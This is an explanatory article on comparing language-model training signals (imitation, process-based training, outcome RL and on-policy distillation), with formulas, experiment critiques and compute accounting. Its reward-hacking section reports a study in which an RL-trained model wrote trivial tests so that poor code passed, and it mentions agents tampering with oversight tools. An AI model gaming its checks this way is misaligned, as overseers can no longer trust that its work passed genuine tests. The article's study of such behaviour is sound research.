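# How to compare AI training signals fairly: imitation, process-based training and outcome reinforcement learning

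## Three kinds of training signal and why they are compared

A training signal is the feedback that determines how training changes an AI model's weights, the numbers that control its behaviour. Language model developers mainly use three kinds. Imitation trains a model to reproduce demonstrations written by people or by another model. Process-based training uses judgements of individual steps or actions, made without waiting for the final result. Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) rewards a model only for the final result of an attempt. Many papers report that one of these signals outperforms another. Such comparisons matter for building capable systems and for safety, since the signals may differ in how much unintended behaviour they encourage. The comparisons are easy to get wrong because data, computing budget and human labour tend to change along with the signal.

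A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To write, it draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of existing text, which produces a base model that can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is any later training on narrower material. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, divides training into pre-training for general capacities, mid-training for knowledge of a domain and post-training for targeted behaviour, such as reasoning through mathematics. Comparisons of training signals mostly concern post-training, in which the model often attempts tasks itself. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the program or model that decides whether its result is correct is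 called a verifier.

### The signals on one small problem

Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens, sells 18 pens, divides the rest equally among 6 bags and adds 2 more pens to each bag. How many pens does each bag hold? The four steps of a correct solution give 60, 42, 7 and 9. The steps in the model's rollout give 60, 42, 8 and 10. The model divides incorrectly in step three, then correctly adds 2 to the wrong result in step four.

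Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), does not use this rollout. Training raises the probability of every token in a demonstrator's solution, so the model practises continuing from 7 but not recovering from 8. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this to a known weakness of behaviour cloning, the older name for learning from demonstrations. A small departure from the demonstrated path leads to unfamiliar situations, where the learner makes further errors.

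In outcome RL, the verifier compares 10 with 9 and returns a reward of zero. Training then makes the whole rollout less likely, including the two correct steps. Correct steps get proper credit only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in successful attempts.

Process-based training needs a person or a process reward model (a model trained to score steps) to judge each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from it onwards counted as incorrect. In the pen problem, two steps would be labelled correct and two incorrect.

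In on-policy distillation, a more recent method, a stronger teacher model scores each token of the student's own rollout. The teacher would give the 8 in step three a low probability, so the student would receive a large penalty for it. The final 10 would receive almost no penalty, because 8 + 2 is 10 even though the 8 is wrong. Thinking Machines show this pattern on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the teacher penalized the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer.

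Papers use the term "process-based" differently. Uesato and colleagues count imitation of full worked solutions as process-based because the demonstrations contain the steps. Reserving the term for judgements of steps separates that signal from imitation, which needs quite different human work.

### The update in a common form

All four methods fit one formula. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives a version of it, which in simplified form is:

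$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here x is the problem, y is a text drawn from a source q, and y_t is its t-th token. The model π has parameters θ. Moving θ along the gradient of log π makes the token more likely, and the weight w_t sets how far to move. A negative w_t makes the token less likely.

| Signal | Source of the text, q | Weight on each token, w_t |
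|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A demonstrator | 1 |
| Outcome RL | The model itself | One advantage, shared by all tokens of the rollout |
| Process-based training | The model itself | A score that depends on the step |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t) |

An advantage measures how good an attempt is relative to the average, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, defines it. The older algorithm PPO estimates that average with a second large model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, saves the second model by sampling several rollouts of the same problem and comparing them with one another:

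$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose three of eight rollouts of the pen problem are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rarer success has more influence on the update. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of GRPO's update.

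Two methods can use the same step scores and still reinforce different behaviour, because they can convert the scores into token weights differently. In the process-based version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's weight is the sum of the scores of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the four steps of the faulty rollout have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The weights are then −2.0, −2.5, −3.0 and −1.5, so training makes the correct first step less likely because later steps scored badly. If each token were weighted only by its own step's score, the first step's weight would be +0.5.

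The formula is incomplete. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) splits the gradient into four parts, including a mask that switches off updates when they could destabilise training. GRPO also penalises drifting too far from a reference model.

As the table shows, the signals differ in where the text comes from as well as in how it is scored. Replacing imitation with outcome RL changes both. *DeepSeekMath* tests these separately. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on sampled solutions with correct answers, all weighted equally. One variant sampled from the model as it was before this training, and another sampled from the model as it was being updated. The scoring rule was the same, but the second variant scored clearly higher after similar early results. When the samples came from the current model in each case, GRPO outperformed rejection-sampling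 fine-tuning, and GRPO with step scores outperformed GRPO with one score per solution. Both source and scoring mattered in this experiment, though it covered only one 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues review an identity that seems to blur the distinction between imitation and RL. Mathematically, imitation is a special case of RL in which the model samples its own text and earns a reward only if it reproduces the demonstration exactly, with that reward divided by the probability of doing so. This is far from how imitation training works in practice, since a model would almost never produce a long demonstration word for word. The demonstrator still supplies information that the model's own sampling would not have produced.

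### Imitation first, then outcome RL

Developers usually apply the signals in sequence. Imitation gives the model a usable format and a starting level of skill, and RL then improves on that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one model trained without the imitation stage, R1-Zero, and one trained with it, R1. R1-Zero went straight from a base model to outcome RL, with 16 rollouts per question and a reward for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the developers began with thousands of demonstrations and then applied RL. They fine-tuned the model again on filtered samples and other data, and finished with a second round of RL that added learned models of human preference to the correctness reward.

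A result reported as "RL beats SFT" may therefore come from comparing imitation plus RL with imitation alone. This comparison measures what RL adds to a model already trained on demonstrations, but not how well RL would work in place of demonstrations.

### Reward hacking and the safety motive

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the task's designers did not intend, which is possible whenever the specified reward does not fully capture what they wanted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step ones. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because raters like agreement is using a single-step hack. To study multi-step hacks, they built a task in which a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary RL, the model came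 to write tests that were correct but so trivial that poor code could pass. Step-level feedback alone did not prevent this, since each step already had its own reward. The hack arose because the first step was also credited with the second step's reward, as in the sums above.

Long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools, make this worse. Outcome RL reinforces whatever behavior preceded a good result, whether that was sound work or interference with the check. Farquhar and colleagues add that longer tasks give an agent more chances to tamper with oversight tools and take it into situations less familiar to people. A commenter on the forum post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* describes the extreme case, in which very long outcome-based training in rich environments continues until models pursue specific outcomes across a wide variety of circumstances. *AGI with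 RL is Bad News for Safety* favors laboratories staying with language modelling, a form of imitation, and not using RL to raise capabilities.

Such a preference matters little if the alternatives are much weaker, so people ask whether they could be competitive. Stuhlmüller and Byun make the optimistic case in *The spectrum* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that was building process-based tools. They point out that engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work without a record of similar launches, because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Process-based training could likewise work for tasks whose outcomes arrive decades late or never, and it would leave no outcome measure to game. Farquhar and colleagues turn a version of this idea into an algorithm in which an overseer scores how promising each action looks, without seeing its consequences,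 and the model optimises that score one step at a time.

There is also a performance argument for process-based training. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Denser feedback should help, and sometimes it does. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, ahead of both imitation and outcome-only RL.

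The doubts are serious, and some come from the same people. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that computer vision and language processing both moved to it. Farquhar and colleagues expect their method to earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition". Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder and no overseer would have approved in advance. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly argues that human examples limit what a model trained by imitation can achieve. On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can already do the task.

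Step judgements can also be hard to obtain, and models can game them too. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek gave up on process reward models partly because general reasoning does not divide cleanly into steps and partly because it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Agent tasks add another difficulty, because a failure may come from an action the agent never took (*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a mixture of process and outcome rewards, and found that the process reward kept rising after the thirtieth update while the outcome reward fell. Fading out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 gave an average score of 0.568 on three task types, about the same as the 0.559 for outcome reward alone.

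*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states formally when process and outcome rewards agree. Maximising process reward also gives the best outcome only if the actions that rank highest on process are among those that rank highest on outcome. But if the outcome measure has a loophole, a process score that always agreed with it would reward exploiting the loophole too. The hoped-for safety benefit of process-based training therefore depends on the two disagreeing at exactly those points. There, a process-trained model will score worse on the outcome reward, though it may be doing the task better. A fair comparison therefore needs an independent measure of the quality of the work, because the outcome reward can't show that improvement.

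Uesato and colleagues measured errors in both final answers and reasoning in their early comparison, which used a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The share of wrong final answers was nearly the same after imitation of worked solutions (22.3%) and after RL on final answers (23.5%). Human raters then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers and found mistakes in 11.4% of those answers after imitation and 19.8% after RL. However, the raters disagreed so often that the plausible ranges, 4.8 to 18.0% and 7.9 to 31.7%, overlap.

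## What the claim that one signal beats another can mean

Two recent studies compared imitation with outcome RL under conditions they described as controlled or matched, and reached opposite conclusions. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models that take images as well as text and tested them on mathematics problems with diagrams. Imitation beat GRPO on three of their four models, and imitation on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained text models to find the explanation that best fits a set of observations (abductive reasoning). Outcome RL raised their models' scores on unseen tasks, while imitation lowered them slightly.

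### What the two studies held equal

Yu and colleagues started both methods from the same Qwen models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and took all training problems from one collection, but much else differed. Imitation made three passes over about 50,000 examples, and RL made two passes over about 30,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was ten times higher for imitation. The demonstrations came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a related 32-billion-parameter model, so most of the models trained by imitation were copying stronger ones, whereas RL used only the correct answers.

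Averaged over four benchmarks, imitation led GRPO by 33.0% to 31.4% on the weakest model and trailed it by 53.6% to 54.2% on the strongest. Yu and colleagues explain that weak models produce few correct rollouts, which leaves GRPO with little to reinforce. But the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also one of the two demonstrators, so another possible explanation is that it had less to learn from the demonstrations than the other models did. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used the same demonstrators throughout.

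Salimi and colleagues matched more of the training conditions. Imitation and RL used the same 1,920 training examples, learning rate and number of passes over the data (five), and trained the same small set of added weights. But the examples lacked consistent worked reasoning, so the researchers showed Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview the correct answers and had it write justifications, typically a few sentences long. In RL, the models wrote their own reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens. Imitation may therefore have taught the models to briefly justify an answer they had been given, while the test required them to find one.

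The researchers ran this comparison on two models and 11 unseen tasks. Relative to the starting model, imitation lowered the average score by 0.41 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.42 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while outcome RL raised it by 5.91 and 3.77. On the DeepSeek model, more than half of the gap between the methods comes from a single task, identifying the culprit in murder mysteries, where RL scored 56.4% and imitation 29.6%.

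### Four claims

"RL beats imitation" can stand for at least four claims, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | What to hold fixed | What to leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: the signal alone makes the difference | Starting model, problems, source of the text, update rule, learning rate, number of updates | The feedback, and whatever changes as a result of it |
| Recipe: the best recipe built on signal A beats the best built on B | Starting model, total budget, test | Everything else, including data, algorithm and settings |
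| Pipeline: adding A to today's pipeline helps more than adding B | The existing pipeline and the budget for the addition | The added stage and its settings |
| Limit: A reaches a higher level as budgets grow | The test and the rule for counting the budget | The size of the budget, with suitable settings at each size |

A second experiment by Salimi and colleagues comes close to testing **the causal claim**. They compared ordinary outcome RL with a version in which a 120-billion-parameter judge model also scored the reasoning. The judge checked how much of the evidence the reasoning covered and whether it ran from evidence to explanation or the other way round. It scored the reasoning as a whole, which is a looser kind of process feedback than scoring each step. The starting models, problems, algorithm and settings stayed the same, and the extra scores added 2.7 points on average across four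 models. The change of reward is the most likely cause, although the researchers used a single fixed random seed.

Every run in the experiment kept the reward for correct answers, so the result shows what the judge adds to that reward, not whether judging the reasoning works better than rewarding the answer. The result also doesn't establish the recipe claim, because the judge took extra resources and nobody put an equal amount into improving plain outcome RL.

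The result of Yu and colleagues with 2,000 examples supports a **recipe claim**, that their imitation recipe gets more out of each training problem than RL does when problems are scarce. The methods can use different learning rates in this comparison because a recipe includes its settings, but trying one setting per method doesn't show that either was at its best. The result also doesn't show why imitation did better, because imitation had the help of the demonstrators. It isn't a reason to drop RL from a pipeline either, since imitation followed by GRPO scored higher than either one alone on all four models.

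The **pipeline claim** is the best reading of the comparison between imitation and RL in *CEDAR-GRPO*. Both starting models had already been through extensive post-training, and DeepSeek had made one of them by training a smaller model on R1's outputs. The experiment therefore compared ways to train a finished reasoning model further, and outcome RL worked better than imitation of short synthetic justifications.

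How much a signal adds depends on what the training pipeline already contains, so a comparison may come out differently for a less developed model. Yu and colleagues also tested DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. Putting an imitation stage before DAPO raised the average score of their weakest model by 7.0 points and lowered that of their strongest by 0.1.

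The claim that one signal beats another can also mean that it has a higher limit. Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Imitation was ahead with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, but between 10,000 and 20,000, GRPO kept improving while imitation levelled off or got slightly worse. These results favour imitation on a small data budget and suggest that RL has a higher limit. The evidence for that limit is weak, because results up to 20,000 examples are a poor guide to budgets many times larger. Imitation's plateau may also be specific to these demonstrators, in which case better demonstrations would raise it.

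### What changes along with the signal

The causal claim is the hardest to test because each signal normally comes with its own text source, feedback density, loss (the quantity that training reduces) and learning rate.

The source of the demonstrations matters even when the training signal stays the same. When Yu and colleagues repeated the imitation training with demonstrations from outside the Qwen family, the model lost more of its general visual ability than it did with demonstrations from Qwen models. Some of the damage that people attribute to imitation may come from the choice of demonstrator.

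The choice of problems can matter more than the signal. When Salimi and colleagues ran outcome RL again on general reasoning problems instead of abductive ones, the gains of 5.91 and 3.77 points became losses of 0.80 and 1.73. Imitation on the abductive problems did better than that, so anyone who compared it with the second RL run would have concluded that imitation beats RL.

Density is how much feedback each rollout receives. Outcome RL gives a 100-token solution one number. A teacher model can give a probability for every token the student could have written at each of the 100 positions. If the teacher's feedback works better, the reason may be its content or its quantity.

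The loss turns feedback into an update, and the same feedback can pass through different losses. In distillation, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. With π_T for the teacher's probabilities, π_S for the student's and v for each possible next token, they are:

$$D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)},\qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

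Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, and mostly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not.

The gradient with respect to the student's raw score for a token v is π_S(v) − π_T(v) under forward KL and π_S(v)[log(π_S(v)/π_T(v)) − D_reverse] under reverse KL. Suppose the teacher gives "so" and "thus" a probability of one half each, while the student gives "so" 0.999 and "thus" 0.001. The gradient for "thus" is about −0.499 under forward KL and −0.007 under reverse KL. Both push the student towards "thus", but forward KL pushes about 70 times harder. In the opposite case, where the student gives a high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher, the reverse gradient can grow without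 limit, while the forward gradient never exceeds 1 in size.

### An experiment that separates the factors

Forward KL usually goes with text from the teacher, and reverse KL with text from the student. When studies find that training on a model's own text works better, the loss may therefore be responsible. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, broke up these pairs. ("On-policy" means that the text comes from the model in training, and "off-policy" that it comes from elsewhere.) They trained a student with 1 billion parameters under a teacher with 8 billion, both from Meta's Llama 3 family, and combined three choices in every possible way:

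- the student or the teacher wrote the text;
- the loss was forward or reverse KL;
- the learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The experiment covered all eight combinations on three tasks, with three random seeds each. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three numbers to reach a target. Every run made 150 updates on 32 problems each. The teacher scored the full vocabulary at each position in every run, so the density of feedback stayed constant.

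The best average accuracy was almost the same whether the text came from the student (72%) or the teacher (73%). The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL scored 71 to 73% regardless of the other choices, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72%.

Earlier studies had credited on-policy training with two other benefits, less forgetting of old abilities and changes to fewer weights. In this study, both depended on the learning rate. On seven benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, average scores changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The share of weights that barely changed was 85.3 to 89.6% at the lower rate and 51.9 to 60.0% at the higher. The two rates differed by a factor of five, half the gap between the imitation and RL learning rates used by Yu and colleagues. So when a study reports that imitation causes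 more forgetting than RL, the learning rate is one of the first things to check.

The accuracies on the medical questions show how the factors interact.

| Loss and learning rate | Student's text | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Forward KL, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Reverse KL, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 59.3% | 46.0% |

Even in this design, the sampling temperature varied with the source of the text. The student sampled at 1.0 and the teacher at 0.5, which made the teacher's text less random. When Piskorz and colleagues swapped the two temperatures, the forward-KL results at the lower rate changed by 0.3 points or less, but the 5.7% in the table rose to 27.0%. Part of that failure therefore came from the temperature. Results in that cell also varied widely between seeds.

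The main findings held in a second model family, Qwen2.5, with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. They also held when the researchers estimated the loss from one sampled token per position, as many on-policy distillation systems do.

Learning from their own text did help students in some cases. When students trained on three-number puzzles tried harder ones with four numbers, those that had learned from their own text had success rates 10 to 15% higher, under both losses and with either one or ten attempts per puzzle. This lead did not reliably last through later training. After 300 updates of outcome RL on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students that had learned from the teacher's text, some of which had started near 0%. This matters for the pipeline claim because the better model at the end of one stage can be the worse starting point for the next.

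In a further test on mathematics problems with answers of several hundred tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL and the lower learning rate gave the best accuracy. The researchers call this suggestive, since they ran each condition only once. Longer answers may well favour on-policy text, because small departures from what the teacher would write can accumulate over more tokens. The study tested no student above 1.5 billion parameters and no reasoning longer than about 2,000 tokens, so it is unknown how far the findings extend to large models on long tasks.

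*DeepSeekMath* found an advantage for freshly sampled text, but that experiment used no teacher's probabilities, so it does not contradict these findings. The results from Piskorz and colleagues weaken one popular explanation for why imitation and RL differ, which is that the text comes from different sources. They did not compare distillation with outcome RL, so they did not measure the effect of the reward itself.

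### Two objections

One objection to controlled comparisons is that identical settings are unfair to a method that needs different ones. The table of medical results supports this objection, because the choice of shared setting can change which source of text wins. At the lower learning rate, a study would report that the student's own text wins by 64 points if it used reverse KL, but that the teacher's text wins by one point if it used forward KL. When each source of text gets the best of its four settings, the scores are 69.3% and 68.2%.

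The remedy is to run every signal at several settings and publish the whole grid. Each row then compares the signals at equal settings, and taking the best entry in each column roughly compares the recipes. A full grid takes a lot of compute, which helps explain why such evidence comes from small models. This one took 24 runs per task on a 1-billion-parameter model.

Practitioners need the causal claim when they want to change part of a recipe. The objection that it is only of academic interest, because they only ever use whole recipes, is fair when they are choosing between two finished recipes at a known cost. But if a low learning rate is what protects old abilities, a developer can keep those abilities while reusing stored text from a teacher, which takes less compute than generating new text throughout training. A developer who replaces an outcome reward with step judgements to reduce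 reward hacking is also relying on a causal claim, that the outcome reward caused the hacking.

Sometimes a combination of factors is responsible. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason only in Spanish and used it to train students on science questions. Students that learned from their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while those trained with any other combination of text source and KL direction switched almost completely to Spanish. A study that varied only the source of the text would have found that it almost entirely determined whether the habit spread if the study used reverse KL, but made no difference if it used forward KL.

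## Matching compute: what to count

How much more compute one training run uses than another depends on what is counted. By one reasonable count, outcome RL uses about 11 times as much compute per problem as imitation. If the count also includes the compute a large teacher model used to generate the demonstrations, the ratio drops below five. A comparison at equal compute therefore needs to state what it counts, and the right choice depends on the claim being tested.

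### The cost of one token

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. When a language model with N parameters processes an input token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass uses about 2N FLOPs. Generating a token also takes one forward pass and uses the same amount of compute.

Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because every layer needs one calculation for its own weights and another to pass the error signal to the previous layer. Training on a token therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N operations. Reading or generating T tokens takes about 2NT operations, and training on them takes about 6NT. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number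 in use.

These estimates leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. In a model with 36 layers that are each 4,096 numbers wide, a common shape for 8 billion parameters, it adds about 7% to the compute for a 4,000-token answer and about 60% for a 32,000-token answer. The estimates are therefore good enough for short answers but too low for long ones.

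### The cost of one problem

Imitation trains on one demonstration per problem, which costs 6NT. If a teacher model has to write the demonstration first, that adds 2N_teacher T.

In outcome RL, the model generates G rollouts and trains on all of them, which takes G(2NT + 6NT) = 8GNT FLOPs. In mathematics, the verifier is often a short program that compares answers, so its compute is negligible. Process-based RL must also run a scoring model over every rollout, and on-policy distillation must run a teacher over every rollout.

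The table applies these formulas to an 8-billion-parameter student, a 32-billion-parameter teacher, a step-scoring model the same size as the student, and answers of 4,000 tokens.

| Method | FLOPs per problem | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of existing text | 6NT | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Imitation, teacher writes the text | 6NT + 2N_teacher T | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Outcome RL, 8 rollouts | 8GNT | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
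| Process-based RL, 8 rollouts | GT(8N + 2N_scorer) | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| On-policy distillation, 8 rollouts | GT(8N + 2N_teacher) | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| On-policy distillation, 1 rollout | T(8N + 2N_teacher) | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Outcome RL takes about 11 times as much compute as imitating existing text. If a teacher model has to generate the text, that takes 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, more than training the student on that text, and including it reduces the ratio to about 4.6. Adding step scores to outcome RL increases its compute by only a quarter if the scoring model is as small as the student, but would double it with a 32-billion-parameter scorer.

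On-policy distillation can use twice as much compute as outcome RL or a quarter as much, depending on the number of rollouts. GRPO needs at least two rollouts of a problem to compare, whereas distillation can make an update from one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student with one, four and eight rollouts per problem and got similar accuracy each time. If a comparison gives both methods eight rollouts per problem, distillation's compute total includes seven that add little to its accuracy.

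Total compute also depends on how many problems a run uses. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, imitation went through about 2.5 times as many examples as RL, counting repeated passes. With the compute per problem from the worked example, RL would have used about 4.3 times as much total compute as imitation, rather than 11 times as much.

### Smaller items that change the total

RL systems usually generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Many systems therefore run the student over each rollout once more before the update, which adds 2N per token. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this pass and counts 10N per token for GRPO instead of 8N. In the worked example, that raises the ratio of outcome RL to imitation from 11 to 13. If the system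 also runs GRPO's reference model, the total is 12N per token and the ratio is 16.

Some rollouts use compute without contributing to an update. DAPO, for example, generates rollouts for problems that it then discards. If it discards half the problems, each problem it keeps takes 10GNT rather than 8GNT.

Answer length can also change during training. Liu and colleagues found that students distilled from an outside teacher wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the limit, which was 7,168 tokens in most runs. A student whose answers grow from 4,000 tokens to that limit generates about 1.8 times as many tokens per rollout by the end. Compute totals should therefore be based on the number of tokens a run generated rather than an assumed length.

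### FLOPs, hours, updates and money

A method can use fewer FLOPs than another and still take far longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base by on-policy distillation and by imitating a teacher's answers, and sized the imitation run to use comparable FLOPs.

| | On-policy distillation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
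| Updates | 60 | 1,500 |
| Problems | 30,700 | 192,000 |
| FLOPs | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Hours on eight A100 GPUs | 148.3 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| MATH500 | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66.5% | 55.4% |

Distillation used 18% fewer FLOPs but took 2.6 times as long. That works out to about 42 trillion operations per second on each GPU in the distillation run and 135 trillion in the imitation run. The gap is probably because a model has to generate text one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle, whereas imitation processes all the tokens of a finished text at once. A teacher scoring a finished rollout also processes its tokens all at once, so FLOPs overstate the GPU time this takes, as Thinking Machines point out.

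The number of updates is the least informative measure here. Distillation needed 25 times fewer updates than imitation, but each one used about 20 times as many FLOPs because it covered 512 problems with four rollouts each, while an imitation update covered 128 single examples. Using fewer rollouts per problem allows more updates for the same compute. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, distillation with one rollout per problem made eight times as many updates as GRPO with eight rollouts, using equal FLOPs.

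GPU-hours are the hours of a run multiplied by the number of GPUs, so they reflect idle capacity that FLOPs do not. They also depend on the hardware and the quality of the software. Zhang and colleagues shortened their distillation run by training on only the beginning of each rollout at first and lengthening that portion as training went on. This took 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 53.0 hours, slightly less time than imitation. Accuracy stayed within about half a point of full distillation on all five benchmarks. So the extra hours in the table came from the schedule used for full distillation.

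Wall-clock time is a separate measure from GPU-hours, since a team can shorten a run by renting more GPUs without reducing GPU-hours. This speedup is limited for methods that train on rollouts, because an update normally has to wait for the longest rollout to finish.

Dollar cost tracks GPU-hours most closely when a team rents its hardware. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the runs in the table would cost about $2,400 for distillation and $900 for imitation. A dollar total can also include expenses that a FLOP count can't, such as annotators' pay or fees for a commercial teacher model. Salimi and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview as their teacher. Google does not publish its size, so outsiders can't count the FLOPs used to generate its output, although they can price that output.

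The comparison by Zhang and colleagues also favours imitation because, as the researchers acknowledge, the imitation total excludes the compute used to write the demonstrations. These came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. By the formulas above, generating text with a model of that size takes about 1.3 times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter student on it. Including generation would raise the imitation total to roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, nearly three times that of distillation.

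### Stored teacher outputs

A teacher's answers, and even its probabilities for every token, can go into storage for later use. The student's own text changes with every update, so a teacher has to score it afresh each time. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show how much this affects the accounts. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, using text from either the teacher or the student. One update covered 32 problems with answers of 128 tokens, and its parts cost the following amounts in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs):

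| | Student's text | Teacher's text, stored scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | 7.7 | 0 |
| Scoring by the teacher | 53.1 | 0 |
| Training the student | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Total | 84.0 | 23.2 |

On this count, an update on the student's text takes about 3.6 times as much compute. The zeros in the last column are correct only for a team that already has the teacher's scores. Counting the forward pass that computes those scores on both sides gives totals of 84.0 and 76.3, a ratio of only 1.1. For a team that computes the scores once and uses them for five passes over the data, the ratio is about 2.5.

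The choice of matching rule affects the result. After equal numbers of updates, students trained on their own text scored 1.8 points higher on average than those trained on the teacher's text. At equal FLOPs, with the teacher's stored scores counted as zero compute, the teacher's text gave better results. It brought the student to 38 to 40% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, within 15,000 to 20,000 TFLOPs, while the student's own text needed considerably more. Those 15,000 to 20,000 TFLOPs covered about 650 to 860 updates. Including the teacher's forward pass would have raised the total for the same updates to 49,000 to 66,000 TFLOPs and removed most of the advantage per update.

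Zhao and colleagues present the stored-score rule as a best case for training on a teacher's text, and they ran this comparison with 128-token answers. Longer answers are harder to store. According to Zhang and colleagues, the complete token probabilities for one 16,000-token answer take 4.8 gigabytes, so 100,000 such answers would fill 480 terabytes. A team could store only the text, or only the most likely tokens at each position, but it would then train on less information.

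### What a saving of 9 to 30 times includes

In October 2025, Thinking Machines reported that on-policy distillation raised a student model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less compute. The comparison was with more imitation, not with RL. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, had reached 60% by imitating 400,000 answers from QwQ-32B.

They did not run the longer imitation training. Instead they extended the trend of the first 400,000 examples and estimated that the student would reach 70% after about 2 million. The extra examples would cost 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs in training. On-policy distillation got there in about 150 updates, with 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher's scoring. Several ratios follow from these figures:

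- With the demonstrations treated as free, distillation costs 9 times less.
- If the teacher has to write the extra demonstrations, at 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, distillation costs about 30 times less.
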